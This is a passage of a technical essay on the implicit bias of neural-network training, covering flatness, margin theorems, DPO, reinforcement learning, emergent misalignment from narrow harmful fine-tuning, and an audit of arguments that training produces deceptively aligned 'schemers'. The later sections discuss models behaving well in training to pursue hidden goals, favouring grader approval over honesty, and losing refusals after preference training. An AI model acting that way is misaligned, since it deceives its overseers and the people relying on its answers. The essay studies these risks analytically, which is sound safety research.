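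Some differences between models can also appear only after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that differ only in weight decay. With decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the pretraining losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the models with decays of 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better than the one with 0.1, despite their higher pretraining losses. Qu and colleagues' Muon- and Adam-pretrained models had similar benchmark scores but also responded differently to fine-tuning, and switching optimisers for fine-tuning lowered the best learning rate. An equal-loss test should therefore include a round of fine-tuning as well as benchmarks on the pretrained model.

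### Whether flatness is the cause

Flatness could explain these differences or only correlate with them. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested whether flatness predicts quality in much larger models. Across nine pretrained models, the trace per parameter had a rank correlation of −0.90 with quality on four business tasks, so flatter models did better. But larger models were also flatter, and after correcting for size the correlation was only about −0.15.

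They then fine-tuned two models with about 8 billion parameters, using 224 combinations of task, learning rate, batch size and tuning method. Models with lower validation loss reliably gave better answers. The trace was a weaker predictor, and in one group of runs the sharper models did better. When two runs had losses within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter model scored higher in 57 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the group.

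Flatness was more closely related to what the models retained. Among eight models, four fine-tuned with Muon and four with AdamW, the trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions. However, the Muon model was flatter and scored higher on IFEval for all four tasks, so any other property that differs between the optimisers could produce a similar correlation.

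A more basic problem, which Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017, is that rescaling the weights can change the trace of the Hessian without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a network computes abx, with weights a and b, and fits its data perfectly under the loss ½(abx − y)². For an input of 1, the trace is a² + b², so it is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1), although both compute the same function. Liu and colleagues reply that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such lopsided weights, because the layers tend to stay balanced.

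That reply is weaker for transformers with normalisation layers. Doubling a scale-invariant matrix divides the curvature with respect to that matrix by four. In the earlier pair of AdamW runs with nearly equal losses, some query and key matrices had twice the norm in one run as in the other. If the two models computed the same function, those matrices would contribute four times as much to the trace in the run where their norms were smaller.

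So a raw trace cannot by itself explain how a finished model answers questions. It may still help predict how the model responds to fine-tuning, because rescaling also changes the size and effect of later gradient steps. In the product example, a gradient descent step that barely moves the output at (1, 1) can overshoot at (10, 0.1).

Rescaling does not easily explain all of the results, though. Liu and colleagues removed dropout and weight decay from the book model, which should have made any scale-invariant weights grow longer and look flatter, but the trace rose by 42 per cent. Adding SAM then lowered the trace and recovered most of the lost accuracy. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but SAM changes the whole course of training, so something other than flatness could have improved the model. A more convincing test would match the lengths of the weights as well as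 the losses, vary the strength of the flatness penalty, and check whether downstream loss changes with the trace.

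## Repeat the checks for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning meets some conditions that pretraining violates. The datasets are small enough for a model to store, and developers sometimes train on them repeatedly until the model predicts nearly every training token. But fine-tuning starts from large weights that already predict text well, so distance from the starting point matters more than distance from zero.

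### The change in the weights

In linear regression, the solution that gradient descent finds can depend on where it starts. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 1) and target 1, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit it. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 1), so gradient descent never changes the difference w₁ − w₂. From (0, 0) it reaches (0.5, 0.5), and from (3, 0) it reaches (2, −1). Each is the fit nearest to its starting point, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) cites a proof that this holds for linear regression in general.

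On separable data, the influence of the starting point fades slowly. Suppose the input (1, 1) has label +1 and gradient flow on the exponential loss starts from (10, −10). At training time one million, the loss is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the weights are about (17.3, −2.7), still 54 degrees from the max-margin direction (1, 1). But the *change* in the weights has pointed exactly along (1, 1) from the beginning. For fine-tuning, it therefore makes more sense to apply a margin theorem to the change than to the weights.

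In deeper models, pretraining also affects which changes are easy for fine-tuning to make. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study linear networks that build each coefficient from products of two weights in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They pretrain the network, keep the first-layer weights, reset the output weights so that every prediction starts at zero, and fine-tune with gradient flow until the training error is zero. Fine-tuning then selects the fit with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty on each feature depends on pretraining.

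With small, balanced initial weights (an overall scale of 0.001) and output weights reset to zero, their formula gives a coefficient of 1 a penalty of about 0.23 on a feature that had a coefficient of 1 after pretraining, and about 2.95 on a feature that pretraining left unused. The relative size of the two layers before pretraining does not affect which solution pretraining reaches in this model, but it does affect fine-tuning, so two networks that compute the same function can generalise differently after the same fine-tuning. Anguita and colleagues saw related effects in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but did not test language models.

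Resetting the output differs from ordinary fine-tuning. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds that, to leading order, the bias depends on which features pretraining used and the signs of their coefficients, but not on the coefficients' magnitudes. Its guarantees require stopping training after the network has learned the new signal but before it learns any irrelevant features.

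### How far a run can move

*WildTrace* (2026) describes post-training runs that make as many passes over the public Olmo 3 data as the *Olmo Hybrid* recipe described earlier, followed by 450 reinforcement-learning steps. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 259,922 preference pairs in the same data. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned on only 5,000 examples for most of their comparisons.

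AdamW moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so the sum of the learning rates over a run is an approximate upper limit on how far any weight can move.

| Run | Peak learning rate | Updates | Ceiling on the movement of one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 5,000 examples, batches of 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 310 | about 0.005 |
| Preference pairs, one pass, batches of 32 | 10⁻⁶ | about 8,100 | about 0.004 |
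| Reinforcement learning, 450 steps of four mini-batches | 10⁻⁶ | about 1,800 | about 0.002 |

For comparison, the earlier estimate for a typical weight in the Open-1B model was 0.047. Most weights move far less than the ceiling because successive updates partly cancel. Weight decay also has little effect. A coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the weights by about 0.04 per cent over the preference run, and *OLMo* (2024), an earlier recipe with three passes in each stage, set the coefficient to zero. The overall size of the weights therefore stays nearly constant, which rules out the unlimited growth in the theorems. The scores can still rise a lot because many small changes to the weights can add up.

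The assumption of small steps is more plausible in fine-tuning than in pretraining. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the sharpness limit for AdamW is about 38 million at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, compared with 84,000 at the peak learning rate of the Open-1B run. LoRA can be an exception because it uses much higher learning rates. O'Neill and colleagues found that 10⁻³ worked best for LoRA, and their runs at a constant 3 × 10⁻³ ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats above those of their best checkpoints.

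### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, on a fixed set of answers. Kopiczko and colleagues show most clearly how closely a model can fit such a set. They trained models on long worked-out solutions, varying the number of passes over the data. Every run in the table below made 51,200 updates of one example each, so more passes meant fewer different examples. Token accuracy is the share of training tokens that the model ranks first. The last two columns average the scores on three reasoning tests.

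| Passes | Examples | Token accuracy, Olmo 3 7B (%) | Test accuracy, Olmo 3 7B (%) | Test accuracy, Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1 | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 12.4 |

The models in these runs have enough capacity to store their fine-tuning data. No example exceeds 10,000 tokens, so even the largest set has at most 512 million. By the earlier estimates, storing that set takes about 1.2 billion bits, and a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 25 billion, although pretraining has already used some of that capacity.

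After one pass the loss is still well above zero. The model ranks the correct token first 75.7 per cent of the time. In the other cases the correct token has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.243 × ln 2, or about 0.17 nats per token. After 32 passes the model ranks every measured token first, which no pretraining run comes close to doing.

Even perfect accuracy on the training tokens does not guarantee the entry condition of the deep-network theorems. If the 1,600 examples average 5,000 tokens, the condition requires a loss below (ln 2)/(8 million), about 9 × 10⁻⁸. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 has perfect accuracy but a loss of 0.105, over a million times that threshold. The max-margin conclusion therefore does not describe a model trained for one or two passes. It could in principle describe a model trained for dozens of passes, but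 checking this would require measuring the training loss as well as the accuracy.

Whether approaching that regime helps depends on the task. Kopiczko and colleagues saw validation loss rise while test accuracy improved, and the gains stopped at about the point of full memorisation. Part of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Olmo 3 finished only 24 per cent of its answers before the length limit after a single pass, compared with 89 per cent after 32 passes. On four business tasks, O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss worsened after about two passes, answer quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss, but additional passes were still not useful.

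### A preference pair that always has the same winner

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common way to train on pairs of a better and a worse answer without reinforcement learning. The DPO loss follows from two assumptions.

The first is that each answer y has a reward r(y), and that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The second is that the ideal model π maximises the average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before preference training. The solution is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). Taking the ratio for two answers removes the unknown constant and gives

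$$r(y^+) - r(y^-) = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right] = m$$

The loss on the pair is −log σ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the logistic loss. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so m is 0 and the loss is ln 2.

Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer y⁺. The average loss is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), and its slope is σ(m) − p. If p is 3/4, the slope is zero at m = ln 3, as in the earlier example with conflicting labels. If p is 1, the slope is

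$$\sigma(m) - 1 = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

which is negative for every finite m. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so it has no finite minimiser. Lowering it towards zero means driving the odds of the losing answer towards zero, whatever the value of τ.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in DPO. The parameter τ should keep the model near the reference, but it has no effect on the solution when preferences are unanimous. In a small sample, preferences can look unanimous when they are not. If 80 per cent of people prefer y⁺, three independent raters will all prefer it about half the time. With one rating per pair, every pair looks unanimous. The paper adds that the older method, which first trains a separate reward model, suffers less because that model usually underfits the preferences.

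Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\left(\frac{m}{\tau} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

IPO gives the change in log-odds, m/τ, a finite target. If the reference gives two answers equal probability, IPO raises the preferred one to 0.62 when τ is 1 and to 0.993 when τ is 0.1. DPO would raise it to 1 in both cases. In an experiment with three answers and 18,000 Adam steps, DPO put all the probability on the winner at every τ tested, while a large enough τ kept IPO near the reference.

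A model can fit a finite target perfectly and still rank a pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds the same amount to every pair's log-odds. If the reference favours the worse answer by 8 and the target change is 5, a perfect fit still favours it by 3. IPO also changes the implicit bias, because a squared loss with a reachable target leads a linear model to the fit nearest its initialization, not to a max-margin direction.

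### Does preference training reach the margin regime?

Preference data are much closer to the theorems' setting than web text is. Each pair is a two-class example, identical pairs with opposite labels are rare, and the model has far more parameters than there are pairs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use these properties to apply the result of Soudry and colleagues to DPO. They replace the network with its linear approximation at the starting weights. Each pair then acts as a single input vector Φ, the gradient of that pair's m, and the score is the dot product of Φ with the change in the weights. If these vectors are separable, the direction of the change converges to the max-margin direction under gradient flow.

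In that limit, only the hardest pairs determine the direction. Sasaki and Sato added up how strongly each of 1,000 pairs had pulled on the weights during training. After one pass, the top tenth of the pairs accounted for 11 to 12 per cent of the total, close to the 10 per cent that an even split would give. In GPT-2 models, this share reached 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 passes. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it reached 44 to 52 per cent after only three passes.

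These figures fit the theorem but are not specific evidence for it, because any logistic loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks well, long before a max-margin limit. The Olmo-based preference run makes a single pass, so each pair contributes to only one update and cannot build up the repeated influence of a support vector. The theorem's entry condition is also hard to reach. For 260,000 pairs, the mean loss would have to fall from ln 2 to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, which requires an m of about 12.8 on every pair if all are equal. With τ = 0.1, as in *OLMo*, the log-odds of every pair would have to rise by 128. A one-pass DPO run is therefore another case of early stopping. The margin result might describe the change in the weights after many passes over a small set.

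Sasaki and Sato also use their theory to explain why preference training seems to change few weights. In their measurements, over 90 per cent of the entries of Φ were near zero, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for supervised gradients. They suggest that this is because the preferred and rejected answers share many tokens, whose gradients cancel.

Sparse weight changes may also come from rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the sparsity in their reinforcement-learning runs came from the 16-bit number format bfloat16. Near a weight of 0.047, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so rounding erases an update of 10⁻⁶. With 32-bit weights, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Rounding doesn't explain the sparse gradients that Sasaki and Sato measured, but a count of unchanged weights is not evidence of a max-margin bias unless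 the number format is precise enough to register small updates.

### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss constrains only the difference between two log-probabilities. Both can fall, as long as the worse answer's log-probability falls faster, and the loss doesn't determine which other answers gain. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this happens even with one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the average probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

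The vectors in the prediction head explain how. Suppose that the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" differ only along one direction, where their values are 2, 3 and −2. A gradient step moves the model's internal vector in proportion to the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is −1 along that direction. The three logits therefore change in proportion to −2, −3 and +2. The step raises the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" relative to both.

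In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Filtering out training pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations largely prevented the drop. The implicit bias here has practical consequences at an ordinary loss and comes from the geometry of the starting model. The margin of the training pairs can rise even while the refusal rate falls, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

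### Reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several of the model's answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. *WildTrace* describes groups of eight. Training makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing.

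Fine-tuning with rewards has no fixed list of correct labels, so there is no smallest margin to maximise. The next batch depends on the current model, several different answers can earn full reward, and a prompt stops contributing to the update once all its answers succeed. The max-margin conclusion therefore does not apply, however long the run continues. This leaves the question of which model training selects among those that earn full reward.

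Shenfeld and colleagues argue that, among the possible solutions to a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning selects one close to the starting model in KL divergence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their scores on unrelated tests, while the supervised models lost much more.

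To find out why, they compared four training objectives on the science questions. The source of the answers affected how far the model moved more than the form of the loss did. Training on the model's own answers kept it closer to the starting model than training on answers from elsewhere, whether or not the objective penalized wrong answers.

For example, suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 to two correct answers, A and B, and 0.4 to a wrong one. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers gives A and B in the ratio 5:1. Training on that distribution moves the model by a KL divergence of ln(1/0.6), about 0.51, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. Supervised training on a dataset that contains only B moves it by ln 10, about 2.30.

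Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches this smallest value, but under the restrictive conditions of a binary reward, a convex family of models, and training described as a series of exact projections. Ordinary gradient steps on three logits behave differently. Each correct answer's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so A pulls ahead of B. By the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1 per cent, the ratio of A to B has grown from 5 to about 33. In the limit, A's probability approaches 1 and the KL divergence approaches ln 2, about 0.69, which is still much less than 2.30. In this example, reinforcement learning therefore tends towards a nearby solution, but not the nearest one.

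The theorem also uses KL in the opposite direction from the experiments. In the experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence from the starting model to the trained one, averaged over the starting model's answers. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of distance between the weights explained only 34 to 58 per cent. So "close to the starting model" should mean close in outputs here, and a theorem about the length of the weight change would miss much of the effect.

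Supervised training does not have to move a model far from its starting point. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and supervised training on the outputs of an already reinforced model matched reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise attributes the difference to sampling from the model itself and to the direction of the KL divergence. Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over a few hundred examples caused no more forgetting than one pass over a large set. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models.

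### Narrow data and broad misalignment

A fine-tuned model can also generalise much further than its training data require. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it with rank-1 adapters on nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*).

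A model could fit the same data by behaving badly only in the training domain, so the broad misbehaviour is a natural case of implicit bias. In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's answers in other domains close to the original ones. The general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one at the same parameter norm, and random perturbations raised its loss less.

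A two-feature linear model reproduces this pattern. Suppose a harmful answer in the training domain depends on a general feature of size 1, present in every domain, and a domain-specific feature of size 0.5. The training target is a score of 1, and both weights are measured as changes from the starting model.

| Change in the weights (general, specific) | Score in the training domain | Score in other domains | Length of the change |
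|---|---|---|---|
| General only: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow only: (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient descent: (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

Gradient descent finds the shortest change that fits, and most of the effect carries over to other domains. The narrow solution needs a change twice as long as the general one. If we add noise in proportion to each change's length, the narrow solution gets twice as much noise. A stability test therefore only repeats the norm measurement unless the noise has the same absolute size for both solutions.

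The measurements are consistent with a minimum-norm account but fall short of establishing it, for three reasons.

Minimum-norm theorems compare solutions that fit equally well. If the general solution has a lower loss at the same norm, a more direct explanation for why gradient descent finds it is that moving toward it lowers the loss faster. The early-stopping inequality from the section on zero loss describes this case better than a limit theorem does, because it implies that a short run does about as well as the best small change to the weights. The inequality applies to smooth convex losses, so it is only an analogy for a language model.

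The norm must also be one that the optimiser favours. Sign descent on the same example gives (0.67, 0.67), with a score of 0.67 in other domains. This solution is also broad, but it isn't the smallest change in the Euclidean norm. In a LoRA adapter, only the norm of the product of the two factors has a clear meaning, because scaling one factor up and the other down by the same ratio leaves the model unchanged.

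Finally, we need to explain why a general solution would be short. In the example, it is short because we made the general feature strong, but in a language model, pretraining must have made that feature strong. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies whether the harmful data and the test questions already have similar representations in the base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This agrees with the two-feature picture, where the spread depends on features that the starting model already has, but the finding could hold even if training doesn't minimise any norm.

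Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also searched for better solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule. None of the 29 schedules described in the abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* produced better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is only weak evidence against the existence of narrow solutions, because the search used one model and one harmful domain, and changing the schedule leaves most of the optimiser's bias unchanged.

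How to measure misalignment is also unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores for identical answers shift substantially with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts also change the result. A model's misalignment can therefore look narrow on one test and broad on another.

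A direct test of the minimum-norm account would train narrow and general solutions to the same loss and measure the size of each weight change in several norms. It would then fine-tune the same model with optimisers that favour different norms and check whether the breadth of the misalignment changes as the account predicts for those norms.

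## Apply the checks to an argument about AI safety

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a narrow rule and a broad rule both fitted the fine-tuning data, and training favoured the broad one. Many arguments about the safety of future AI systems concern a similar choice between goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a standard example from the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level instead. The two goals earned the same reward in training and led to different behaviour only afterwards.

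### Arguments about which goals training selects

The most worrying case is a model that behaves well in training only so it can pursue some other goal later. Researchers call such a model deceptively aligned, or a schemer. In training it behaves just like a model with the intended goal, so which one we get depends on the inductive bias of training. Inductive bias here means every tendency to prefer some solutions over others, including tendencies from the architecture.

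*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives two arguments that gradient descent will probably produce schemers. If the result depends heavily on the path of training, a model will first pick up rough proxy goals and learn a lot about the world. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal is then a small change with a large benefit, because it gives the model a reason to do whatever its trainers want. If the path matters little, training finds the simplest model that fits. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while an aligned model's goal has to specify what its trainers want. Hubinger adds that the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood.

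Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, thinks the difference in simplicity may be quite small. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty anyway, so only the extra complexity of using one of them as a goal matters. Carlsmith's rough bound is that 50 bits are enough to point to an average concept among 2⁵⁰. At one parameter per bit, that is a negligible part of a model with a trillion parameters.

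Schemers also have to do extra reasoning, which may make training less likely to produce them. Carlsmith distinguishes two possible reasons. The extra reasoning might lower the reward, or training might favour fast computation even at equal reward. Only the second is an implicit bias, because in the first the schemer fits the training objective less well than a model that doesn't scheme.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against the idea that schemers are likely because so many goals would lead to scheming. The same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit the training data and generalise. But a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems generalises to new ones.

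One reply is to count settings of the weights instead of functions. Consider a tiny classifier with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two weights, each −1, 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The nine weight settings produce six different functions, and four of the settings produce the function that always outputs 0. A random weight setting therefore produces this function with probability 4/9, compared with 1/6 if we pick one of the six functions at random. Counting weight settings can therefore predict that networks generalise, if functions that generalise occupy more of the weight space.

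Nobody has done such a count for goals, and the answer would depend on how we sample the weights. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares this to a puzzle about choosing a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how we choose it.

### Three kinds of support

These arguments draw on three kinds of support, and each needs a different further step before it applies to a language model.

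Theorems about gradient descent describe where a specified algorithm goes. For example, *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2026) covers steepest descent in homogeneous networks. To apply such a theorem to a real training run, we have to show that the run meets the theorem's conditions.

**Evidence about randomly drawn networks** concerns how much of the weight space each function occupies. Hubinger relies on work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that training and random sampling of weights produce a given function with similar probability, given that the function fits the data. Carlsmith also cites Mingard's evidence that random weights produce simple functions more often. To apply this evidence to a language model, we have to assume that its training behaves like random sampling among the networks that fit the data.

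A related argument uses Bayesian inference, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple misaligned solution with a complex aligned one that has a lower loss. If δ is the difference in loss and Δλ the difference in a measure of complexity, then, ignoring smaller terms, Bayesian inference prefers the simple solution as long as

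$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\delta}$$

where n is the number of examples. With δ = 0.001 and Δλ = 10, the simple solution wins up to about 117,000 examples. So even data that favour the aligned solution may not be enough to select it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues carry this over to gradient descent as a hypothesis, supported by an experiment in which small transformers approached a simpler solution before a more complex one.

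**Observations of trained models**, such as those from CoinRun, need no theory of training, but they may not extend to other models or goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents in grid worlds also learned proxy goals when training maximised their average reward. Methods that aim to reduce the largest shortfall from the best possible reward were more robust. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current misalignment increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluations. None of these observations shows how often training would produce a schemer.

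| Argument | Main support |
|---|---|
| Hubinger, if the path matters little | Randomly drawn networks, and trained networks that generalise late or improve with size |
| Hubinger, if the path matters a lot | Trained models that differ between runs, plus reasoning about which changes improve performance |
| Carlsmith on simplicity | Estimates of what a goal costs to represent |
| Belrose and Pope against counting | Trained networks that generalise |
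| Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues | A theorem about Bayesian inference, plus an experiment on small transformers |

None of these arguments relies on a max-margin theorem. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites Lyu and Li's theorem as one of several reasons to expect small weights, but the paper is about generalisation, not goals.

### An audit of the margin argument

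A direct appeal to the theorems would go like this: an honest rule and a rule that only pleases the grader both fit the data; gradient descent selects the one with the larger margin; so the model will learn that one. It needs five premises:

1. Both rules fit all the training data equally well.
2. Training selects the solution with the largest margin, in a norm that we know.
3. One of the two rules is that solution.
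4. We know which one it is.
5. The run gets close enough to the limit for the margin to determine how the model behaves.

The first premise fails in pretraining. Web text has no grader, and it contains dishonest writing as well as honest writing, so a model that always predicted the honest continuation would mispredict every lie. In preference training, the premise holds only if the grader never prefers a dishonest answer. If the grader makes mistakes that the model can predict, the pleasing rule has a lower loss than the honest rule, and we don't need implicit bias to explain why training selects it.

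The third premise can fail even when the theorem applies. Suppose that in every training pair the better answer scores 1 higher on a feature for honesty and 2 higher on a feature for approval. With weights of Euclidean length 1, a linear model has a margin of 1 if it uses only honesty and 2 if it uses only approval. The largest margin is 2.24, for a blend with weights in the ratio 1:2. Gradient descent from zero finds this blend, so it selects neither single-feature rule. Sign descent would find equal weights instead, so models trained with the two optimisers can choose opposite answers on a new pair, as in the earlier example with a single training point.

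The remaining premises depend on the earlier checks.

| Check | Pretraining | Preference training | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable data | Only for a network far larger than current ones | Usually | On conflicting data, the selected solution changes |
| Loss near zero | No | Not in one pass, perhaps after many | The run never reaches the state described |
| Homogeneous network | No | No, but a linear approximation may work | The selected solution changes |
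| Small steps | Often not | More plausible | In deep networks, the selected solution changes |
| Plain gradient descent | No | Usually not | A different margin, so a different solution |
| Repeated full dataset | No | No, usually one pass in small batches | With fresh data, there is no fixed set to fit |

The inference fails for pretraining because the assumption about the loss doesn't hold, whatever we assume about the other rows. It fails for the same reason in preference training with the usual single pass over the data. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of correct labels, so the margin in the second premise isn't defined.

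The argument is strongest when training makes many passes over a small set of preference pairs. Even then, the theorem would describe only the change in the weights, and only while a linear approximation holds. Without that approximation, the theorems for deep networks guarantee only a KKT point, which may not have the largest margin. We would also have to measure the margins of the two rules in the norm determined by the optimiser, which nobody has done for honesty in a language model. *Position* (2026) proposes testing the theorem itself by tracking the normalised margin after the training error reaches zero and checking whether the classifier turns towards the max-margin solution. This test does not apply to pretraining, because the training error never reaches zero there.

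A weaker claim still holds, which is that when two features both predict the labels, gradient descent initially gives more weight to the stronger one. In the example, the first step raises the weight on approval by twice as much as the weight on honesty, whatever happens later. This claim doesn't require separable data or a loss near zero, and it applies to training with a single pass over the data. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) also studies a weaker kind of alignment early in training rather than the asymptotic limit.

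For a language model, this is a hypothesis to test, because the strength of a feature depends on the starting model, and a different optimiser may affect the feature differently. A test would use questions where the honest answer differs from the one that would win approval, and track how the model's answers change during fine-tuning. It could show that a model relies too much on approval, but not that the model has a hidden long-term goal.

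### A reassuring version of the argument

The same theorem can seem to show that honesty is easy to teach. Suppose that in 2 per cent of the training pairs, the honest answer leads by 1 on honesty and trails by 2 on approval, and a careful grader still prefers it. The max-margin solution for the whole dataset then uses honesty alone. Rare examples count as much as common ones in this limit, so a few of them seem to be enough to teach honesty.

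But a finite run can end somewhere else. Under gradient flow on the mean logistic loss, starting from zero, the weights at time 10 are about 0.97 for honesty and 1.31 for approval. The mean loss is about 0.06, yet the model gives the honest answer a probability of only 0.16 on the conflicting pairs. That probability rises above one half only after about time 60. If half of the pairs were conflicting, the weight on approval would stay at zero throughout.

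Whether a few such examples are enough therefore depends on the length of the run and the strength of the features. They were enough in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, according to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay.

Belrose and Pope argue instead that neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

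This argument also assumes that the bias survives pretraining and that a subtle change in the text is a small change in the model's internal representation. There is reason to doubt the second assumption, because adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question. The bias may still make a sharp switch slower to learn when training does not reward the switch, but that does not justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent. Nor does the fact that networks generalise well. Their success shows that training does not pick at random among the functions that fit the training data, but a schemer would also do well on new examples that resemble that data.

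### "Simple" in the weights and in words

Arguments on both sides appeal to simplicity, which can mean a short description, few parameters or a small weight norm. Musat proves a link between description length and weight norm. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For certain networks, the smallest possible weight norm (suitably scaled) approaches K/log₂K as K grows. If this already held at K = 1,000,000, the network would need about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest allowed size. The position of each such weight among the zeros can store many bits, though its value stores almost nothing.

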